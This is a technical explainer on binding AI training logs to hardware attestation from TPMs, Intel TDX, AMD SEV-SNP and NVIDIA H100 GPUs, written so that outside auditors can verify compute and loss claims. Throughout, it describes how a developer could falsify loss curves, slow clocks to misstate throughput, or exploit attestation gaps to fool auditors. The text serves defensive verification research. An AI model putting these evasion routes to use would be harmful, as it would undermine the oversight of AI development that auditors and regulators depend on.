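# Binding logged training metrics to attested accelerator hardware

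## What a signed training metric would have to prove

Training metrics are the numbers a developer records while a machine-learning model learns, such as the loss (a measure of prediction error), the reward in reinforcement learning, the size of the gradients, and the number of tokens processed per second. The log that holds them is an ordinary file or database, and anyone with write access can add a line to it. Many processors can now sign statements about the software loaded on them, using a key the manufacturer put in the chip. Similar signatures on a training log might let an outsider tell the metrics of a real run from made-up numbers.

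The machine owner is the developer who controls the servers and might want to falsify the log, and the verifier is the outside party who checks the evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both the verification of computing workloads and verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems.

Audit law is beginning to create such verifiers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, and give that auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The governor signed the Act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A bill in Congress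 could displace state audit duties, though Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports a redraft that would preserve stricter state laws. The Illinois audit concerns compliance with the Act's safety duties, and its provisions do not single out training logs. But an auditor will probably need to read those logs to find out what a developer trained and how much computation it used.

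### From the GPU to the log

Take one line from the log of a language-model run: step 12,000, loss 2.31. A step is one update of the model's weights on one batch of text. The loss at that step is an average over the N tokens (word fragments) in the batch:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct next token)

A loss of 2.31 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, since e^2.31 is roughly 10.1.

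The logged loss is first computed on a graphics processor (GPU). Small programs called kernels run the text through the model, and the last one writes a single value into GPU memory. A large run spreads each batch over many GPUs in many servers. Each GPU holds the loss for only its own share, and the servers exchange values over the network to compute the mean. So the logged number depends on machines other than the one that writes the log. With 1,000 GPUs and equal shares, a single GPU that contributes −97.59 instead of 2.41 lowers the mean from 2.41 to 2.31. This kind of loss can never be negative, but a reader of the log can't see the impossible value because the log shows only the mean.

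The mean still has to reach the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor. The CPU normally queues work for the GPU and runs ahead without waiting for results, as NVIDIA's *Writing Sync-Free Code* explains. A Python statement that needs the actual value interrupts this. PyTorch's *Host-to-device syncs are bad too* (2026) describes the usual case, a call to `.item()`, which makes the CPU wait for the GPU to finish. Waiting slows the run, so it is faster to read metrics back in bulk. One logging method in the PyTorch documentation gathers several metrics, copies them to the CPU with a single wait, converts them to plain Python numbers and passes them to the tracking service in one call.

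From then on, 2.31 is a number in the server's main memory, and any later line of the script can change it. The script may round it, and also attaches a name and a step number. The step number is only a counter that the script keeps.

The tracker, the program that stores metrics and draws the curves, comes last. Weights & Biases, a widely used tracking service, adds whatever a script passes to its log call to the run's history. It saves the data in a folder on the developer's own machine before uploading them. The most basic example in its documentation logs a loss of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.9, both typed by hand into the call. Timestamps are no more reliable, because the caller can set those too. MLflow's *Log Metric* describes a popular open-source tracker in which the caller can set both the time and the step, and the current time is only the default. Databricks' *Log Metric* lists the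 same fields for a hosted version, and NIST's *metrics reference* lists them for a tool from the US standards agency.

A short loop on a laptop could therefore produce steps 1 to 12,000 of a run that never took place, with a plausible curve and dates going back a month. This isn't a defect in the trackers, which serve researchers who record their own work and have no reason to fool themselves.

### Rewards and throughput take other routes

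In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers to produce a reward. Unlike the loss, this reward often originates outside the accelerator. The grader may be a program that runs unit tests on ordinary CPUs, a checker that compares final answers with stored ones, or a second model on a third party's servers. If the log line for step 12,000 also included a mean reward of 0.64, the training GPUs might have received that figure as an input. Evidence about the GPUs would then not show how the figure was produced. A verifier would also need evidence from the grading machines and from their connection to the training GPUs.

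Throughput is a count divided by a time. Suppose a training step processes 4 million tokens in 10 seconds, or 400,000 tokens per second. An administrator who makes the server's clock run at half speed can double the logged figure to 800,000 without changing any kernel or making the logged loss incorrect. One remedy is to measure activity on the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters for clock cycles or other signs of computational activity, ideally read through a protected environment. But a cycle count alone does not give a duration, because a chip's frequency varies.

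Which metric a developer would falsify also depends on the motive. A developer who wants to impress would understate the loss, while one who wants to stay below a legal threshold, such as Illinois's 10^26 operations, would understate throughput or the length of the run.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing 2.31 to 2.30 in the log gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An auditor who received the log's hash in March can therefore detect an edit made in June. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) includes a checksum of the training logs among the claims that a developer should attach to a finished model. But a developer can hash an invented log just as easily, so the hash doesn't show where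 the log's contents came from.

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this file. How much that proves about the metrics depends on who holds the private key. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype in which a training platform hashes the dataset, the model and the metrics and signs the result with a single key pair that the platform manages. A verifier can catch later tampering by the engineer who submitted the job, but the platform's operator could use the same key to sign anything, including false metrics.

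So the key has to sit somewhere the owner cannot use it freely. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind several of the relevant standards, describes such an arrangement. Each device has a unique built-in key pair and a certificate in which the vendor vouches for the key. In attestation, the device signs claims about itself and a verifier checks them against a policy. The component that holds the built-in key is called the root of trust, because every later signature depends on that component working as intended and on nobody having copied the key.

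Most of the signed claims concern software. Before a program starts, a component that is already running computes the program's hash. Security engineers call this hash a measurement, an unlucky word in a discussion of metrics, because it measures nothing about training. The verifier compares it with a reference value, the published or agreed hash of the approved program. As the Trusted Computing Group points out, a software hash only becomes meaningful through a link to something real, such as an audit of the code. (Writers on AI governance also use "attestation" more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to technical assurances about a model's performance or fairness.)

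An owner could also save a good signature and present it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the device includes in what it signs. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the loss may still be old, because a chip can sign a loss of 2.31 from last month together with this morning's nonce.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose code and data the operating system and administrators cannot read or alter, provided the vendor's assumptions hold. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the standard account, in which this isolation holds even if an attacker controls the operating system, and attestation lets a remote party confirm which program is inside before relying on its output.

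With these parts one can write down a minimal signed metric. Let r be the record (step 12,000, loss 2.31), H(r) its hash, m the measurement of the program that submits it and n the nonce. The device returns

σ = Sign(m, n, H(r))

and the verifier checks the signature against the vendor's certificate, m against the reference value, n against the number sent out, and H(r) against the record received. If H(r) is missing, the owner can put a perfectly valid attestation next to any number at all.

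### Four claims behind one number

A verifier who accepts σ as proof that "the loss was 2.31" has accepted four claims:

1. Genuine hardware: the signing key belongs to a real device of the stated make.
2. Known code: the software on that device matches a reference value.
3. Origin: that software computed 2.31, as opposed to receiving it from elsewhere.
4. Declared training: the computation was step 12,000 in the training of the model that the developer has declared.

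Each claim depends on the ones above it, because a counterfeit device could sign any measurement its maker chose. A claim can still hold if the ones below it fail.

Genuine hardware can run unknown code. The owner could buy a real server and load a program hard-coded to output 2.31 at step 12,000. The certificate would be valid and the signature would verify. An auditor could detect the program only by comparing the measurement m with a reference value, and only if someone had read the code behind that value. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and a session key signs the code and data that follow. That scheme also requires the auditor to have detailed logs of all the software and data to interpret the signatures.

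Even if the verifier knows what code signed a metric, the number may have come from elsewhere. Suppose the verifier has read the logging program, and m matches. If that program accepts values from a separate training script that nobody measured, it will sign either 2.31 or 1.31. This gap is hard to close when the protected environment covers only the CPU, because the loss comes from a GPU outside it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* addresses this layout. Its design keeps the optimizer, the model state and the checking logic inside the TEE, leaves the heavy gradient work to an untrusted GPU, and recomputes a random part of that work to catch false results. The method treats the GPU's numbers as claims to test, and it is sensible to treat 2.31 the same way.

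Even if the measured program did compute 2.31 at its own step 12,000, entirely inside a protected environment, the record (12,000, 2.31) doesn't identify the model or the data. Model size, data and learning rate are usually passed to a training program as settings, so the same approved code can train a model of one billion parameters or several hundred billion. The owner might run it on a small model as a decoy while the real run proceeds elsewhere. The batches might also contain text that the model has already memorized, which lowers the loss without improving the model's ability.

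What would exclude them is a description of the whole step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, state the condition precisely. Write θ for the model's weights, s for the optimizer's internal state, d for the batch of data and f for the declared update rule. Step i is valid if

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Their system writes compact fingerprints of all these quantities into a signed chain, where every entry depends on the one before, and replays a random sample of steps to check whether the equation holds. The equation does not include the loss value. A claim about training is a claim about weights and data, and the loss can be recomputed once those are fixed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* similarly lists the log's checksum as one claim among several, alongside the identity of the data, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters, the type of accelerator and the hash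 of the finished model. The model's hash matters because a flawless log could otherwise belong to a model that the developer never released.

### The owner as suspect

How hard the four claims are to prove depends on who might be lying. Here, that is the machine owner, who has administrator rights on every server and physical possession of them. Administrator rights let the owner replace the operating system, the drivers and the tracker, set the clock, choose every input, restart a run, and repeat it until the curve looks right. Physical possession also lets the owner attack the circuit boards and the wiring between chips. The verifier has the vendor's certificates, a set of reference values and a nonce, but may have no access to the building.

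Vendors of confidential computing, the commercial name for work inside TEEs, mostly have in mind a customer who rents a machine from a cloud operator and wants proof that the operator has not interfered, as in the Trusted Computing Group's account. The customer wrote the program and wants it to run as intended, so a TEE that shuts the operator out solves much of the problem. When the developer owns the machines, however, the operator and the author of the program are the same party. A TEE can keep the owner's administrators away from the program's memory, but the owner has already decided what the program does. Isolation then helps the verifier only to the extent that the verifier knows what code is running inside the TEE and controls, or at least records, its inputs.

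Research on proving training does not always assume so strong an opponent. Liu and Sharma treat the trainer as malicious, with full user-level control of the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. However, their practical version signs inside deliberately scrambled software, and they state as an engineering assumption that the trainer cannot forge the software's behavior or extract its code. An owner with administrator rights and unlimited time in private is the person most likely to break that assumption. Moving the key into hardware requires a different assumption, that the owner cannot extract the key from the chip or make the chip sign a false measurement. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training through gradient signals, calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary" because it depends on isolation that researchers have shown to leak.

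The threat model assumes that the owner cannot break hashes or signatures and cannot enlist the chip's manufacturer. The Trusted Computing Group notes that separation between vendor and cloud operator lowers the risk of collusion, but also that cloud providers increasingly make their own silicon. This weakens the second assumption, because a developer that trains on accelerators of its own design would issue the certificates for the keys that sign its own metrics.

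## Where the signing keys sit in a server

The formula σ = Sign(m, n, H(r)) treats the signing device as one component with one key, but a server built for AI training has several signing devices. It often has a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that accumulates measurements and signs them. The main processor and each GPU have their own keys, and the network cards that carry gradients to other servers may too. For the log entry from step 12,000, with its loss of 2.31, the most important properties of each device are whether software can submit the hash H(r) to it for signing and whether the same signature also identifies that software.

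### The TPM

A TPM does not inspect anything itself. Software on the main processor sends it hashes, and the TPM folds each hash into one of its platform configuration registers (PCRs) by a fixed rule:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

Suppose a register starts at zero when the machine powers on. The first piece of firmware hashes the next component, sends that hash m₁ to the TPM, and only then starts the component. The register now holds R₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. The new component does the same for the boot loader, whose hash is m₂, and the register then holds R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂). Software cannot write R₂ into the register directly, so an owner who has booted a modified boot loader has no practical way to produce the value for the approved one. A restart clears the register, but it also restarts the measuring. The weak point is the first piece of code, because no earlier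 code has measured it.

A verifier checks the register contents using a quote, a signed structure that the TPM produces on request. The caller names a signing key, chooses a set of registers and supplies a short piece of data called qualifyingData. According to the tutorial *TPM2 Quote*, the quote contains a signed hash of the register values, not the values themselves. The machine sends the values separately, along with an event log of what its software measured since power-on, both unsigned. The verifier replays the log with the update rule and compares the result with the register values, then hashes those values and compares that hash with the signed one. If the owner deletes a line from the log, the replay produces a different final value, so the one signed hash protects the whole list. The verifier still has to recognize each entry, usually from a list of known firmware checksums.

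The verifier's nonce n normally goes into qualifyingData. A program could put H(n ‖ H(r)) there instead, so that the quote also covers the log entry r. Software can also extend a register with H(r), or have an ordinary key sign the hash through TPM2_Sign, a separate command in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). Quotes normally use a "restricted" key, which signs only structures that the TPM has built itself. Without that restriction, an owner could compose a false quote in main memory and have the chip sign it. No key restriction can ensure that the metric is real, because the TPM cannot observe the GPU and will sign the hash of a loss whether it was computed or typed in.

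A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. Its maker certifies an endorsement key, which identifies the chip, and the chip generates a second key, the attestation key, for signing quotes. To confirm that both keys are in the same chip, a verifier can encrypt a secret to the endorsement key so that the TPM releases it only if it also holds the attestation key. The owner's physical access to the chip and its wiring is a separate security problem.

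A virtual TPM is a program that answers the same commands as a physical TPM. No chip maker can certify it, so a verifier has to trust whoever runs it. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes the virtual TPM on its machines as software-based, managed by Google, and covering boot loader activity and kernel integrity. If a developer rents such a machine, the outside verifier relies on Google, which has no obvious reason to help the developer fake a loss curve. If the developer owns the servers and runs the virtual TPM on the host (the server's operating system, hypervisor and administrators), the developer also holds the signing key, which is no better than the platform-managed key in *AIBoMGen*. An owner could address this by running the virtual TPM inside a protected environment and having the processor sign a statement that includes the virtual TPM's public key. The verifier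 would then rely on the processor.

### An Intel TDX quote, step by step

Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is a processor feature for running a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel calls such a machine a trust domain. An Intel program called the TDX module stands between the CVM and the host. Intel (2025), in the module's base specification, describes how a quote comes about:

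1. **Launch measurement.** The host loads the CVM's first memory pages, and the TDX module builds up a SHA-384 hash of them in a register called MRTD. The hash takes in the address of every page and, where the loader asks for it, the contents in chunks of 256 bytes. Once the host finalizes the build, MRTD can no longer change.
2. **Run-time registers.** Four further registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], start at zero. Software inside the CVM extends them by the rule RTMR[i] = SHA384(RTMR[i] ‖ x), which Intel modeled on the TPM's.
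3. **Report.** A program in the CVM requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing, called REPORTDATA. The TDX module assembles the security versions of the processor and of itself, MRTD, the four run-time registers and the 64 bytes. The processor adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that requires a secret key both to make and to check. Only the processor can use that key, so nobody can check the report on another machine.
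4. **Conversion.** The CVM sends the report to the quoting enclave, a small program in a protected region of its own, outside the CVM. The enclave has the processor check the MAC and then signs the report's contents with a key whose public half anyone can use. The result is the quote.
5. **Verification.** The enclave generated its signing key at random when it first started. A second enclave certified that key, using a key that Intel had certified. The verifier follows these certificates back to Intel and compares the registers with reference values.

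The host helps deliver the report in step 4. According to a kernel developer's patch description on Patchew, an archive of software patches, the quoting enclave can run only outside the CVM, and a CVM without a network channel to it can ask the host to pass the report along. An owner can therefore refuse or delay a quote, but can't alter the report without breaking the MAC. Converting the report into a quote can also fail for innocent reasons. The processor's MAC key can change if an administrator updates the microcode or the TDX module between steps 3 and 4, or if the CVM moves to another server. Intel recommends that the CVM then produce a fresh report, and repeat this three to five times if necessary. Such an update may well happen during a training run that lasts weeks, so a missing signature in a log does not by itself prove tampering.

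The 64 bytes are too few for a training log, but they can hold a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the log. TDX does not interpret them, so an owner could put the hash of an invented loss there and still receive a valid quote. But the signature also covers MRTD and the run-time registers, which identify the software loaded in the CVM that supplied the 64 bytes. If an auditor has read that software and found that it submits only losses it has received from the GPU, the auditor can trace the hash back at least to the program's input.

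How much software the registers identify depends on the boot process. On Google Cloud, MRTD covers the virtual firmware and the run-time registers cover the rest of the boot chain. Users can also extend RTMR[3] with measurements of their own programs. A quote that matched only on MRTD would therefore identify the firmware but not the training program that ran.

The host fills in MROWNER, which identifies the CVM's "owner", and MRCONFIGID, which describes its configuration, at initialization, so both are labels chosen by the party under suspicion. Intel also lets the loader leave out of MRTD the contents of pages that the CVM's own code will wipe and initialize. An auditor who approves a reference value for MRTD has to check that the code does wipe them, because the host could otherwise fill those pages with anything without changing MRTD. The host may also attach a "service" domain to a CVM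 without the CVM's approval, and such a domain can read or write some of the CVM's control data. The report includes a hash of any attached service domains, and a verifier who ignores it could miss one. Intel currently supports only one type, which handles migration between servers.

According to Intel's TDX white paper, a CVM has to trust the processor hardware, Intel's authenticated code modules, the TDX module and the quoting enclave. The host operating system, the BIOS and the platform's administrator are outside the trust boundary, which suits a verifier who suspects the owner. The white paper also puts attached devices outside the boundary, so a GPU needs its own evidence before the CVM can rely on its results.

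On processors with a suitable security engine, a dedicated CVM can take over quoting from the enclave, and the security engine certifies the CVM's key. Intel's list of TDX documents includes a draft specification, last updated in February 2026, for a TDX module extension that handles quoting. Another entry describes Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let a remote party establish who physically controls a server. Intel presents them as extra protection against physical attacks. If a developer keeps the log on its own machines, such an endorsement would only confirm that the party under suspicion controls the hardware.

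### AMD's security coprocessor

AMD's counterpart is SEV-SNP, and AMD calls its quote an attestation report. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate core with its own firmware, builds the report and signs it directly, with no local MAC to convert and no quoting enclave. Software inside the CVM sends the processor a request, and AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) allows that request to include guest-supplied data, as TDX does with REPORTDATA.

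The usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The coprocessor derives it from a secret unique to the chip and the security patch levels of the relevant components, according to the IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for expressing AMD's attestation data. Updating a chip from an old, vulnerable patch level therefore changes its key, and a verifier can refuse the old one. The alternative is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), a key from AMD's key service that the host loads into the coprocessor. The CVM can ask for either one, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. A verifier who wants to know which physical chip signed a metric should require the VCEK, because it is derived from that chip's own secret.

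In October 2024, AMD also added a command that lets the host request a report about a CVM. Such a request doesn't come from the measured software, so a verifier of training metrics should accept only reports that the CVM itself requested. The same revision changed a field of the report to accommodate requests from both the host and the CVM.

AMD's hardware report covers less than TDX's. The IETF draft describes it as covering the security configuration of the host environment and the launch configuration of the virtual machine. Google Cloud similarly says that it covers the hardware and firmware environment, and uses a virtual TPM of its own to report on the boot loader and kernel. With TDX, Google describes all of these measurements as rooted in hardware. The difference hardly matters to a customer who trusts Google, but it matters a great deal on a developer's own AMD servers, where the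 evidence about the kernel could come from a virtual TPM that the developer runs. One remedy is to include the kernel and the logging program in the image that the coprocessor measures at launch, though every software change would then require a new reference value.

Google notes that all virtual machines on a server share the coprocessor and that the host can throttle a CVM's access to it. If a logging program needed a fresh hardware signature for every training step, the owner could easily stall the log and blame congestion. The program could instead request one signature for the hash of many entries.

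### The GPU's key hierarchy

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPUs sign reports. The fullest account is in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), which studied the H100 by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepting calls and comparing the results with the company's patents. Each H100 has a unique, unchangeable Device Identity Key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. NVIDIA claims that the private signing key in its later Blackwell GPUs is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

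The identity key does not sign reports directly. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to derive a second key pair:

attestation key = KDF(fused secret, firmware measurements)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way formula that turns secrets and other inputs into a key. Other firmware leads to another key, much as a patch changes AMD's VCEK. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. This gives a chain of five certificates:

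NVIDIA root → model → provisioner → device identity → attestation

The GPU supplies the last two certificates in the chain, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the first three. A malicious driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verification software uses its own copy. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

The boot order matters because an early component could misreport a later one. A post by an NVIDIA engineer, which Gu and colleagues cite, lists the order as an external security chip, if the board has one, then the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor and a secure processor called SEC2. The driver supplies the System Processor's firmware from the CVM's side, and the Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part of that firmware before it runs. An owner can therefore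 choose among NVIDIA-signed firmware but cannot, by design, write new firmware for the GPU.

It is still unclear which engine handles attestation. According to a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference, it is the Foundation Security Processor, but in NVIDIA's patents it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2 and argue that the choice makes no difference to security, since both engines are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a verifier who accepts NVIDIA as the root of trust. The choice would matter more to someone trying to find out which firmware can access the key.

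### Is the nonce the only outside input?

A GPU report contains hashes of firmware and configuration, along with version identifiers. NVIDIA's documented verification flow, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, gives an application no way to add a training loss or step number. In Google Cloud's instructions for its GPU attestation tool, the command that collects evidence takes a device type, a 32-byte nonce and an output file name, and the GPU includes only the nonce in its signed evidence. In the documented designs, the nonce is therefore the only data a user can put into the signed evidence, apart from the firmware and settings that the GPU measures.

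A program could get the GPU to sign a fingerprint of a log entry by submitting the fingerprint as the nonce, because nothing in a 32-byte string shows whether it is random. The program would compute H(n ‖ H(r)) with a 32-byte hash function, and a verifier who knew n and r could recompute the result later. The signature would show that somebody had fixed the entry before the GPU signed, and that the GPU was running approved firmware at the time. But the logged number, 2.31, would still have come from a program on the CPU or been typed in by the owner.

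REPORTDATA has the same weakness, since TDX doesn't check it either. But a TDX quote also identifies the software in the CVM that supplied the data, while a GPU report identifies the GPU's firmware and not the program that chose the nonce, which runs elsewhere. A practical design therefore puts the GPU's evidence into the CPU's quote. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does this on a server with TDX and an H100, using REPORTDATA to bind both the measurements of a training operation and the GPU's attestation token to the quote.

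The combination depends on the driver in the CVM. Google Cloud calls an official driver the root of trust for GPU attestation, because the driver sets up the encrypted session with the GPU under a standard called SPDM. If the owner has altered the driver, the training program may be exchanging data with something other than the GPU that signed, even though the GPU's signature is valid. Google recommends Secure Boot, a setting that allows only drivers signed by the operating system's distributor to load. An outside verifier needs evidence of that setting, or of the driver itself, in the CPU's measurements.

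Timing is another difference. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, before the CVM receives any secrets. A GPU report from start-up could be three weeks old by step 12,000. A verifier can request a new report with a new nonce, but that report will also describe the GPU's state, not the work it has done.

### Network cards

Network cards carry the values that servers exchange to compute the mean loss. Some have their own processors and operating system. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes how the company publishes reference PCR values for each software and firmware release, so that a verifier can compare them with a platform's attestation. These include only values that stay the same across devices and configurations. A verifier can therefore use them to confirm a firmware release, but probably not to check settings that differ between data centers,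 such as where a card sends its traffic.

This evidence uses TPM registers, so the rules for TPM quotes apply, including the field for caller-supplied data. Software on the card could use that field to commit to data it had seen. If the training software encrypts its traffic before it reaches the card, the card's software could commit to little more than packet counts and sizes. Approved firmware also does not check the metrics, so a network card running it would have delivered the earlier example's impossible loss of −97.59 unchanged.

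### The keys side by side

| Device | Who provides or certifies the key | What it measures | When | Can software have its own data signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | The TPM's maker certifies an endorsement key, and the chip generates the quoting key | Whatever hashes software sends it, normally firmware and boot software | At each boot stage, and later if software extends a register | Yes, through qualifyingData, a register or a separate signing command |
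| Virtual TPM | Whoever runs it, unless a processor quote covers its key | The same as a discrete TPM | The same as a discrete TPM | Yes, but an owner who runs it on the host can sign anything |
| Intel TDX | Intel certifies a key that in turn certifies the quoting enclave's key | The CVM's initial contents, then whatever software in the CVM adds | At launch, and during the run | Yes, 64 bytes of REPORTDATA or a run-time register |
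| AMD SEV-SNP | The coprocessor derives the VCEK from a chip secret, or the host loads a VLEK from AMD's service | Host security configuration and the CVM's launch configuration | At launch | Yes, through guest-supplied data in the report request |
| NVIDIA GPU | NVIDIA fuses an identity key, and the GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements | GPU firmware and configuration | At GPU start-up, with a report on request | Only the 32-byte nonce |
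| Network card with TPM registers | The maker, as for other TPMs | The card's firmware and software | When the card starts | Yes, for software on the card, through the quote |

In these designs, the signature on a training metric has to come from the CPU or a TPM, while the GPU signs only for its own state. TDX is the best fit for a developer's own servers because one hardware-rooted quote can cover the boot chain, the logging program and the hash of the log entry. SEV-SNP can do much the same if the launch image already contains the logging program. A discrete TPM can sign the same hash, but it does not protect the running program from the owner's administrators.

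A verifier would then hold two signatures for step 12,000. The processor's signature ties the record "loss 2.31" to a known program, and the GPU's signature confirms that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware. Neither proves that the GPU computed 2.31. That link depends entirely on the measured program's code, which has to read the loss from the attested GPU over the protected session and pass it on unchanged.

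## What a GPU's attestation report covers

The GPU's signature for step 12,000 covers a fixed list of facts about the chip, which does not include the loss. The most detailed independent account of that list is a study of the H100 that Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University presented at MLSys 2026. The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the first with a confidential-computing mode. In that mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

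The researchers used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, but gave a CVM only one GPU at a time because their host did not support more in confidential mode. CUDA, the software that training programs use to run work on the GPU, is closed-source, so in addition to instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers, the researchers substituted a modified encryption library and recorded which keys CUDA used. They could not observe the firmware inside the GPU, so their findings about traffic to and from the GPU are firmer than those about its internal workings.

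### The 64 records

An H100 report contains 64 measurement records. Each record contains the measurement type, a size, and a hash of one component, such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block of metadata identifies the firmware and driver versions.

NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. One manifest is for the driver version and another is for the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verification software reads both versions from the metadata block, downloads the matching manifests from NVIDIA and checks their signatures. It then merges the manifests into one list of allowed values and compares the report's records with it. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

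If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work. That state doesn't prove that anyone checked the report, because either the attestation software or the user can set it, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). An outside verifier therefore needs the signed report itself.

The report's coverage of the driver is less clear than its coverage of the VBIOS. Most of the driver runs on the CPU inside the CVM, where the GPU has no obvious way to hash it. But Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA usually bundles firmware for the GPU's System Processor with each driver release, and the GPU can measure that firmware. The driver's reference values therefore probably describe the bundled firmware, not the code in the CVM. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is consistent with this reading. It places the driver only inside the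 CVM and requires someone to register the hash of the CVM's disk image as a separate reference value. If this reading is right, only the CPU's measurements would reveal a modified driver.

### What the host can still reach

Outside confidential mode, a server's administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers through a memory window called BAR0. Confidential mode turns on a filter that hides most of them. To test this filter, Gu and colleagues used a program to read the whole 16-megabyte window, about 4.2 million four-byte fields, in both modes. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 (0.02%) returned a non-zero value.

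The 99.78% figure overstates the filter's effect, because 80.25% of the fields already returned errors in normal mode. The number of fields with non-zero values is a better measure. It fell from roughly 333,000, or 7.94% of the fields, to 1,042, which is still a reduction of more than 99%. Some registers have to stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what these 1,042 do, and the researchers call on the company to explain them. Their program only read the registers, so the scan does not show whether the host could also change any of them.

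They also found a weakness in the control messages between the driver and the GPU, which pass through memory that the host can read and write. The driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of each message but leave most of the metadata, such as sequence numbers and queue positions, in plain text. An owner could use the metadata to follow the driver's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop messages. The researchers describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity, but did not demonstrate a changed computation. They recommend encrypting the metadata. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but do not mention a reply in their paper.

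The loss takes another route. When the training script calls `.item()`, a unit called a copy engine should encrypt the value 2.31 as it leaves the GPU's protected memory, and CUDA decrypts it in the CVM. A counter goes up by one with each transfer, so if an owner recorded the encrypted loss from step 11,999 and substituted it at step 12,000, the counter would not match and the integrity check would fail.

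Gu and colleagues saw CUDA retrieve the keys that this design requires and inferred the rest of the description above. They rate the confidentiality and integrity of CUDA's traffic as unknown because the software that handles it is closed source. They found no flaw in the path the loss takes, but they could not confirm that it is protected.

### What the report leaves out

Verifiers usually work with a list of named statements, or claims, that NVIDIA's verification software produces from the raw records. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents every claim. Version 3 of the list has 31 claims for each GPU. Thirteen concern only the manifests, such as whether the software could download them and whether their signatures were valid. The others cover the GPU's certificate and signature, the nonce, the hardware model, a device identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, secure boot, debugging, and whether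 the measurements matched. An optional claim identifies the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link several GPUs in one server.

| Fact about the run | In the GPU's evidence? | Where else a verifier could look |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine NVIDIA chip, with its model and identifier | Yes | |
| GPU firmware | Yes, as hashes and versions | |
| Driver | Its version, and probably its bundled firmware | CPU measurements of the CVM |
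| Secure boot and debugging | Yes, as on or off | |
| Confidential mode | Not as a claim of its own, but probably in the configuration records | CPU measurements of the software that checks the mode |
| Program running on the GPU | No | CPU measurements, if they cover the software that loads the program |
| Model weights and training data | No | Hashes that a measured program records |
| Loss, reward, step number | No | The log of a measured program |
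| Amount of work done | No | Counts that a measured program keeps |

In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked about the gap in the lower half of the table: whether a report could identify the process, container or model running at a given moment. The claims list has no field for any of them, probably because the records describe the firmware and settings that prepare the GPU for work, while the kernels that compute a loss arrive later from the CVM. A GPU with a perfect report could be computing step 12,000, training another model, or sitting idle.

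The facts that the report covers go out of date slowly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that hardware mechanisms prevent anyone from changing the firmware between the time it loads and the next reset. A report from three weeks before step 12,000 therefore still describes the firmware correctly if nobody has reset the GPU since. The claims list does not include a count of resets, but a reset should delete the GPU's session keys, so an unmodified driver in the CVM would probably detect that its encrypted connection had broken. To learn of a reset this way, the verifier again relies on software that the CPU has measured.

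### Activity counters

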